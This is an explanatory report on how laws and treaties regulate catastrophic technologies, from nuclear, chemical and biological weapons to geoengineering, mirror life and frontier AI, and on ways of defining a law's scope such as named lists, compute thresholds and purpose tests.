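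Accounts differ on whether an informal limit replaced New START. Two days after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant reports that the two governments did not have even an unspoken understanding. The six months would have ended in August anyway.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement had no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. Kang, in *Trump, Xi,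 Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. China has long insisted that the other two make deep cuts before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement before the meeting left out that condition, which may be an opening for talks on limits or may mean very little.

The smaller arsenals are no more constrained. France plans to enlarge its stockpile and announced in March that it would stop publishing the stockpile's size. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, though its preparatory commission is building a worldwide monitoring network. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons.

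### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all its members, without exception, from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction and still inspects industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not accepted the convention's obligations.

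The best-known loophole in the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. Rhodes and Kemp list this among the convention's recognised weaknesses because governments interpret it differently. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. Members decided in 2021 that spraying chemicals of this type, which act on the central nervous system, does not count as legitimate law enforcement. The convention does not cover ordinary factory accidents. A disaster like the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, falls under national industrial safety law because nobody there was making a weapon.

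The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. Members are supposed to send in yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the ones that arrive.

The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing the convention, even though it was one of the three official depositaries. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Inspections might not have uncovered the whole programme, but that story would have been harder to keep up if foreign inspectors had been asking to see the plant.

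The three bodies behind these treaties differ enormously in size:

- The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, of which safeguards take only a part.
- The OPCW's 500 or so staff had a budget of about €70 million when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it.
- The biological convention runs on a couple of million dollars a year. Its members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth person to its three-person support unit.

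This comparison is slightly unfair to biology, because a treaty without inspections needs fewer people and other institutions do related work. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) has more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, many of which would help to detect and contain an outbreak, whatever its cause. But they would mostly act after people had fallen ill. The small unit also has very little capacity to keep up with scientific developments, whereas the OPCW has a scientific advisory board.

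UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A committee monitors how states carry out the resolution, but it has no inspectors.

### American rules on pathogen research

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing weapons, so it doesn't prohibit a biologist from making a virus more contagious to study vaccines. National rules have to cover that work. The American rules have changed a lot since May 2025, when Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous and ordered agencies to write a permanent policy.

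The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with a biological agent counts as such research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. Earlier American policies relied more on lists of named agents.

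Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get funding if a new review body of officials and outside experts recommends it. Scientists first assess their own proposals, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of those they certify as harmless. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to universities. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy is also planned to start that month. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese) reports that 40 projects officials paused in 2025 remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

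The biggest gap is in privately funded research. The policy sets conditions on federal grants, so a company that takes none can do the same experiment unless some other law forbids it, such as the federal rules on certain listed pathogens. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. Universities with federal funding must still report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, but institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight.

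The prohibition also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves certain foreign institutions or individuals. A scientist could therefore use a federal grant to design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but not to make it. Unusually, the policy has no general exemption for the military, but an agency can ask the review body to decide within 30 days instead of the normal 90 if the research is critical to national security.

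### Changing the climate on purpose

The oldest treaty in this field is the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1976. Governments negotiated it after the United States tried to use rainmaking as a weapon in Vietnam. It forbids members to attack one another by manipulating the environment if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It does not restrict peaceful projects, and Rhodes and Kemp point out that the preamble even describes them favorably. A government that sprayed reflective particles to cool its own farmland would not violate the treaty, even if the rains then failed in a neighboring country.

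Rhodes and Kemp think ENMOD helped curtail research into weather modification, because American work had declined sharply by 1979. That is possible, but the scandal over Vietnam could have had the same effect without a treaty.

The closest thing to a global rule on peaceful geoengineering is a 2010 decision by members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which they reaffirmed in 2016. It calls for no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision isn't binding, though people often call it a moratorium. The convention has no means of enforcing it, and the United States has never joined the convention.

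A stricter rule for the oceans has been adopted but is not yet in force. In 2012 an American businessman dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds off western Canada to make plankton grow, partly in the hope of selling carbon credits. The next year members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would ban this kind of ocean fertilisation except for genuine research with a permit. Members could later extend the amendment to other marine techniques. It takes effect only when two-thirds of members have accepted it, and only a handful have. Even then, it would not apply to aircraft releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, the most discussed form of solar geoengineering.

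That leaves general international law and national statutes. Customary international law requires states to avoid serious harm to their neighbours' territory, but Rhodes and Kemp doubt that this would deter anyone. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject.

In the United States, a 1971 law requires people who modify the weather to report it to the federal government, a much weaker rule than requiring a licence. Tennessee and Florida have since banned releasing substances into their air to alter the weather or dim the sun. Such bans can keep aircraft releasing these substances out of a state's airspace, but particles released elsewhere can still affect the state because they spread around the world.

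### Technologies that do not exist yet

Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". Enzymes and immune cells recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might not be able to infect it either.

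In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and that several of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror organisms. They deserve credit for arguing against their former goal. The report's biology is an inference from how ordinary microbes and immune systems work, because there is no mirror bacterium to test.

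The group thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports their view that reaching it even within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates ten to 30 years.

Official bodies have mostly responded to mirror life with advice. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urged governments to agree on international guardrails well before anyone could build a mirror organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror molecules are a much smaller concern than self-replicating mirror organisms, though some scientists would stop earlier, at mirror ribosomes, which make mirror proteins. ORF Middle East lists meetings hosted by the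 US National Academies, the Institut Pasteur and the British government's science office, among others.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, that governments can't wait and adjust the rules as they learn, because containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects that others are pursuing it, and to start now on the slow work of legislation and treaties.

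The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that mirror life may be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has built it yet and by most accounts it would offer few benefits. That seems right about the benefits to society, but Kalra and colleagues also worry about scientists who reject the warnings and governments that imagine they could control mirror life as a weapon, and both groups would see the benefits differently.

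No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to Huxiu. The strongest official rule is in a footnote to the American pathogen policy, which counts "creation of mirror organisms" as a way of making an agent more harmful and so makes such work ineligible for federal funding. The Biological Weapons Convention would presumably cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but a privately funded laboratory that made one out of curiosity might break no law.

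Atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by placing individual atoms or molecules in exact positions, is even less regulated. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in 1986, and the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, later drew up voluntary guidelines. No treaty or statute deals with the technology specifically. Existing law would still cover some of its products, such as nerve agents, which are illegal however they are made. But nobody licenses the machines, and no agency is responsible for monitoring whether someone is close to building one.

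### Artificial intelligence

Safety rules for AI have changed the most since 2019. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, along with much research done before a product reaches the market.

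American law on frontier AI comes from the states:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, in force from 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.
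- **Illinois's SB 315**, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar duties and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. A developer chooses most of its own safety measures, publishes them, and faces penalties mainly for failing to follow them or for hiding an accident. Outside audits should make it harder to fake compliance, but the first ones in Illinois are more than a year away.

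The three federal proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December 2026 would be considerably stronger. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would have that regulator evaluate models but would set no binding federal safety standards.
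- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways.

Congress had passed none of them by early December.

There are very few binding international rules. Rhodes and Kemp found almost no rules for cyberwarfare, which they include in their map of AI-related dangers, with two minor exceptions. One was the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how existing law applies online, which only NATO members had endorsed. The other was an information-security agreement among six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

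### Exemptions for states and armed forces

Most of these rules are weakest where a government takes the risk. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and accept only voluntary safeguards on civilian sites they choose. Even states without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses. Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines, could become the first country to use this exemption.

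The biological convention permits research for protective purposes, so an army may grow a dangerous agent to test a vaccine against it. From the outside this can look like the early stages of a weapons programme, and without inspections other countries have to guess which it is. The EU's AI Act excludes defence, and so does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The AI laws in California and New York exclude risks from lawful federal activity.

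The two clearest exceptions to the usual military exemption are the chemical convention and ENMOD. Under the chemical convention, inspectors have visited military depots and watched armies destroy their own stocks. ENMOD applies only to hostile uses, such as a military plan to alter another country's weather, and does not cover peaceful civilian projects. The EU's AI Act does almost the opposite, regulating civilian uses of AI and exempting military ones.

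Governments have practical reasons for these exemptions. States write the treaties, and the nuclear powers would not have signed one that disarmed them at once. A treaty that exempted them but limited the spread of the bomb was probably better than a stricter one they would not join. Military secrets also make inspection difficult.

But the military exemptions are hard to defend on safety grounds, since a pathogen that escapes from an army laboratory is as infectious as one that escapes from a civilian laboratory. The Sverdlovsk leak and the Castle Bravo test were both accidents in military programmes. A government could let its own civilian safety agency inspect military laboratories and still keep its secrets, because the agency's staff can hold security clearances.

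### Danger or past disasters?

The table puts the main rules beside the harm that came before them.

| Technology | Main rules | Who checks | Largest gap | Earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Ban for most states | IAEA | Nine existing arsenals | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Civilian reactors | National licences | National regulators | Military reactors | Chernobyl |
| Chemical weapons | Total ban | OPCW | Policing; a few non-members | Gas warfare |
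| Pathogens | Weapons ban; US funding limits | No international inspectors | Private research; secret programmes | Limited wartime use; laboratory leaks |
| Solar geoengineering | Ban on hostile use | Nobody | Nearly all peaceful use | Rainmaking in Vietnam |
| Mirror life | US funding ban | US funding agencies | Private and foreign work | None |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | None | Nobody | Everything | None |
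| Frontier AI | EU and US state laws | EU AI Office; state officials | Military use; most other countries | No catastrophe so far |

Past disasters explain much of this. Gas killed soldiers in the First World War, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, shortly before governments finished the chemical convention. The reactor convention followed Chernobyl within a decade. The rules for the two technologies that had caused no earlier harm amount to a single footnote.

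There are exceptions, though, in which legislators evidently acted on a forecast. The AI laws and the American decision not to fund mirror life both came before any catastrophe from those technologies. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, but no biological attack has approached the scale that people feared when they wrote the 1972 convention. These measures are mostly disclosure rules, funding conditions and a ban that nobody verifies, all of which cost governments less than inspections would.

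The danger a technology poses only partly explains how closely it is regulated. Engineered pathogens could plausibly kill as many people as a nuclear war, and far more than chemical weapons could, yet the Biological Weapons Convention has a far smaller staff than the bodies that oversee nuclear and chemical weapons. The last limits on the American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, although the arsenals had not become less dangerous.

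In a useful comparison from outside technology, Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-volcanic eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts about once in several hundred thousand. Yet the international arrangements for asteroids are much better. Volcanoes have also killed vastly more people in recorded history, so past disasters can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that space agencies can track an asteroid and perhaps deflect it, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

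Something similar may explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty doesn't. Inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent, but they learn little from weighing organisms, which can reproduce. The major powers had also concluded that chemical weapons were not much use to them, so they gave up little by joining the convention. They did not conclude this about nuclear weapons, and wrote a treaty that mainly restricts other countries. Disasters often prompt governments to write rules, and how strict the rules become depends largely on what inspectors can measure and what powerful states are willing to give up. This explanation is partly guesswork because there are so few cases, but it fits the table better than danger alone does.

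## How can a law draw the line?

Engineers, inspectors and judges need to know which cases a safety law covers. Laws already in force define this in at least five ways. They name the dangerous things, set a numerical threshold, prohibit a purpose, describe danger in general terms, or specify which organisations must comply.

### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett drew up six requirements for legal definitions, mostly from European and American law. He wanted to test definitions of AI, but the requirements work for any technology:

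- A definition should not be over-inclusive, meaning that it should leave out cases that need no rule. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality.
- It should not be under-inclusive, meaning that it should not miss cases that do need a rule. Otherwise the rule will be ineffective.
- It should be precise enough that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it.
- It should be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
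- It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with the information they usually have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Some of these criteria have legal force. American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and EU courts can annul a disproportionate one. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice, so a badly outdated statute can still be valid.

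The word "AI" does poorly on these tests. Some definitions cover any machine that can achieve goals in the world, which includes chess programs. Read literally, the same definitions exclude a self-driving car that is too bad at recognising pedestrians to achieve its goal, even though such a car needs a rule. Schuett recommends that legislators define a law's scope without the term, by describing how a system works, what people use it for or what it can do, preferably in combination. One of his examples is a rule for facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and are used by law enforcement.

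Schuett prefers to define terms in the statute, although courts regularly interpret vague words. He argues that some words are much vaguer than others, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He admits that his preference partly reflects his training in a civil-law country, where terms are defined by statute more often than in Britain or America.

### Named lists

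The simplest method is to list what the rule covers. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, counts 23 entries on AI, 12 on solar power and five on biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require licences for the other 26.

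China's proposed export controls are only partly a safety rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets some of the AI entries as protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property and others as protecting the state. The ministry also gave safety reasons. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, was concerned that software able to write and modify malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure. Because the entries on a list need nothing in common, the proposed bans can include both techniques for making pathogens more dangerous and a method for making silicon wafers 70 micrometres thick or thinner.

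Most entries on the Chinese list contain technical figures. The one on large AI models covers their weights, source code and architecture if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

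According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October 2026, while four had passed the second. Laboratories choose how many parameters a model has, so one could stop at 1.9 trillion. The third test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and counts several kinds of ranking. These include how heavily people use a model, so a weak but popular one might qualify.

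The top-ten test can't go out of date, because the top ten improve as models improve. But a company can't be sure whether its model is on the list until it has seen what its rivals released that week. A model can also drop off the list without becoming any less dangerous, because better ones have appeared.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, such as a model whose developer has posted the weights online. This exemption is sensible for an export control, since there is no secret left to protect, but it would be perverse in a safety law because a dangerous model does not become safer when everyone can download it. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. The list was still a draft when Akin described it on 20 November, although exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since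 16 October.

Lists are precise and easy to understand and apply. But they miss anything that hasn't been added yet, and how serious this is depends on the procedure for adding things. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, defines a "controlled substance" as one listed in any of five annexes. It has a fast procedure for one kind of change and a slow one for another.

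The fast procedure tightens the limits on substances already in the annexes. UNEP's *Article 2* requires members to try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision normally binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. This procedure has made the treaty much stricter. The original version would only have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. The consolidated text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires richer countries to cut their use to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses.

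Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. UNEP's *Decision IX/1* records that by November 2011, 196 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment but only 171 had ratified the 1999 one. So for more than a decade, some members had no obligation to phase out a chemical that the others had agreed to phase out.

The protocol also shows that when a law names one substance but not its relatives, industry may switch to a relative. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Members did not add HFCs to the annexes until 2016. Manufacturers were not evading the treaty, because its purpose was to protect ozone and HFCs did that. But a similar substitution could do more harm under a law on dangerous viruses or nerve agents.

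Governments are understandably wary of making additions to the list as easy as adjustments. A country that lets a majority add anything to the list doesn't know what it will be asked to give up, as it does when it accepts tighter limits on CFCs.

### Numerical thresholds

A law that only listed dangerous substances by name would treat a bottle of chlorine like a tank of it. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 therefore sets a threshold quantity for each substance. (It is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976.) A site comes under the directive if it holds at least 0.1 tonnes of arsenic trioxide, but for some ammonium nitrate fertilisers the threshold is 5,000 tonnes.

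A site might hold many substances, each just under its limit. To deal with this, the operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit and adds up the results. The directive applies if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1,

where q is the quantity on site and Q is the limit for that substance.

Suppose a factory holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a limit of 10, and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a limit of 50. Neither reaches its limit alone, but the fractions add up to 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so the factory is covered. Operators do separate sums for health, fire and explosion, and environmental dangers. Chlorine and ammonia both count towards the health sum because they are toxic to inhale.

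A second, higher set of limits brings stricter duties, such as a full safety report. These limits are 25 tonnes of chlorine and 200 tonnes of ammonia. With 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, the factory's sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365. This is below 1, so the factory has only the lighter duties, which include notifying the authorities and having a policy for preventing major accidents.

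The sum is precise, and a plant manager can do it on paper. It is also crude, because it does not reflect whether the factory stands beside a school or in a desert. Like any threshold, it has a sharp cutoff. With 5 tonnes of chlorine and 24 of ammonia, the total would be 0.98 and the directive would not apply. But unlike most thresholds, it works well even when people try to avoid it, because an operator who cuts stocks to get under the limit makes the neighbours safer by leaving less gas to escape.

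Laws on frontier AI use a similar threshold, set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

For most language models, anyone who knows two figures can estimate the total:

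training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. The 6 comes from the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, which is about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

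6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under California's. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would require 1.2 × 10^26 training operations and exceed both thresholds.

In designs called mixture-of-experts, only a small part of the model works on each token, so the estimate counts only the active parameters. If a model had 2 trillion parameters, used 50 billion of them at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 9 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, but it would still meet the parameter test in China's draft. ChinaTalk suggests that this is why the parameter test matters for Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing power and often build models this way.

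### Why compute thresholds wear out

The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model falls over time as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less, whereas the amount of chlorine that can kill a crowd stays the same. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that this falls to a third each year. It will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Developers could then build the ability while staying below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP almost immediately, and below the EU's threshold of 10^25 shortly after the second year.

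Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so companies far behind the frontier start training models above 10^25 FLOP. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss more of the models it should cover while also covering more that it shouldn't.

Computation after training causes a second problem. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or running many copies as a team. California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total, but not the computation the model uses while working on a task. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability using a small fraction of the compute.

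A compute threshold can cover the laboratories now near the frontier unevenly. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the level of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, although it describes Chinese companies as fast followers of the frontier. If those figures are right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover a leading American model but no Chinese model released by late October 2026, including some whose weights anybody can download.

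Critics have concluded that compute is a poor basis for regulation. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that compute thresholds miss harmful systems that need little compute, such as bots that spread misinformation, and catch harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. The second objection is weaker against the actual statutes. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models and California's only to foundation models, which have similarly broad uses, so an ordinary climate model falls under neither. The thresholds do miss misinformation bots, but a law about catastrophes probably doesn't need to cover them.

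Regulators have mostly tried to repair the thresholds since 2025 and have not abandoned them:

- In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.
- The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.
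- SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating. The legislature would still have to act on the advice.
- China's draft puts compute beside two other tests, any one of which is enough.

The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its test results or its number of users, while the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question. So in Europe 10^25 serves less as a fixed boundary than as a way for officials to decide where to look first. This seems the best use for such a number, because compute is one of the few things a regulator can estimate before a model exists, and the estimate costs almost nothing.

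### Prohibition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention draws the line by intended purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, wherever it comes from and however it is made. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

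The convention therefore allows chlorine in a waterworks but bans it in a bomb. The ban applies even though chlorine is not on any of the convention's three schedules, which list chemicals for declaration and inspection. Investigators from the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

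Novichok agents are a harder test because the convention's negotiators did not list them. Soviet chemists developed this family of nerve agents from the 1970s, largely in secret. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Both survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison months later died. Although no Novichok was on the schedules at the time, anyone who made or kept one as a weapon was already violating the convention, because it was a toxic chemical with no permitted purpose.

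Members added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019. From June 2020, states had to declare them and follow the convention's tightest limits, including a ceiling of one tonne on a country's total holdings of all chemicals in that category. Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself on the list. A ban limited to the schedules would have missed it, but the general purpose criterion covered it automatically.

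By Schuett's tests, the criterion is extremely flexible and spares nearly all harmless work. It is less practicable, because inspectors can't see what a chemist intends. The clause about types and quantities helps, since a laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks would find it hard to justify holding a hundred tonnes of nerve agent. The clause helps much less in biology, where a tiny sample can be grown into a large stock.

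The larger gap in a purpose test is that it misses accidents, since nobody involved meant any harm. A law on AI or pathogens that copied the chemical convention's wording would cover weapons but not accidents, which are what many people fear most about both technologies.

### General standards of danger

A drafter who wants to cover accidents without naming technologies can describe the danger itself. American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has done this for a long time. People who carry on an "abnormally dangerous activity" must pay for the harm that makes it dangerous, even if they took every reasonable care. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, gives courts six factors to consider:

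- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people or property;
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The factors have no fixed weights, and judges can reach different results in similar cases. In 1972 the Supreme Court of Washington applied strict liability to a company whose petrol trailer came loose on a highway and caused a fire that killed a teenage driver. In 1990 a federal appeals court declined to apply it to a manufacturer whose acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, leaked from a railway car near Chicago. The court reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, though one could argue the same of the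 trailer accident.

If a laboratory in the middle of a city made flu viruses more contagious, it would probably do badly on the fourth and fifth factors, and scientists would argue for years about the sixth. Even the first factor, a high degree of risk, is hard to apply, because the concern about such a laboratory is a small probability of an enormous disaster. For frontier AI, the answer may depend on how a judge describes the activity, since using a chatbot is very common but only a few companies train frontier models.

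A later version of the *Restatement*, published in 2010, reduces the six factors to two. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everybody involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. This test is clearer, though judges still have a lot of discretion in deciding which risks are "highly significant".

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a standard that handles small probabilities better. Its articles on preventing harm across borders apply to lawful activities that risk causing "significant transboundary harm" through their physical consequences. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles, a government should authorise such activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the countries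 that might be harmed.

The commission considered attaching a list of activities but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make any list outdated. Its text would cover a nuclear reactor near a border, a laboratory that leaks pathogens and a programme to dim the sun. It probably would not cover a central bank that ruins a neighbour's economy, because that harm is not physical. It is much less clear whether the text covers an AI model that damages foreign computer networks.

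The UN General Assembly has commended the articles to governments, but states have not turned them into a treaty. States did not have to accept a specific limit on any technology, which may be why nobody objected very strongly to the wording.

Standards of this kind cover almost every activity they should and hardly go out of date. But they are imprecise, and often nobody knows whether an activity falls under one until a court decides after an accident. That uncertainty is tolerable in a law that compensates victims, but it is a serious defect in a law meant to prevent a disaster, and a worse one in a criminal statute.

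### Rules for particular actors

The last method is to consider who is using a technology before considering the technology itself. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid these duties by splitting itself in two. Banking law similarly requires stricter supervision of the biggest banks than of a local savings bank that makes the same kinds of loans.

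Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They propose that the main trigger for regulation be a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than a feature of any single model.

One argument for basing the threshold on a company's spending rather than a FLOP count is that it should identify the right companies for longer. Developers may change how they build models every year or two, but advancing the frontier has so far remained very expensive. A spending threshold would also exempt universities and start-ups that happen to train one large model.

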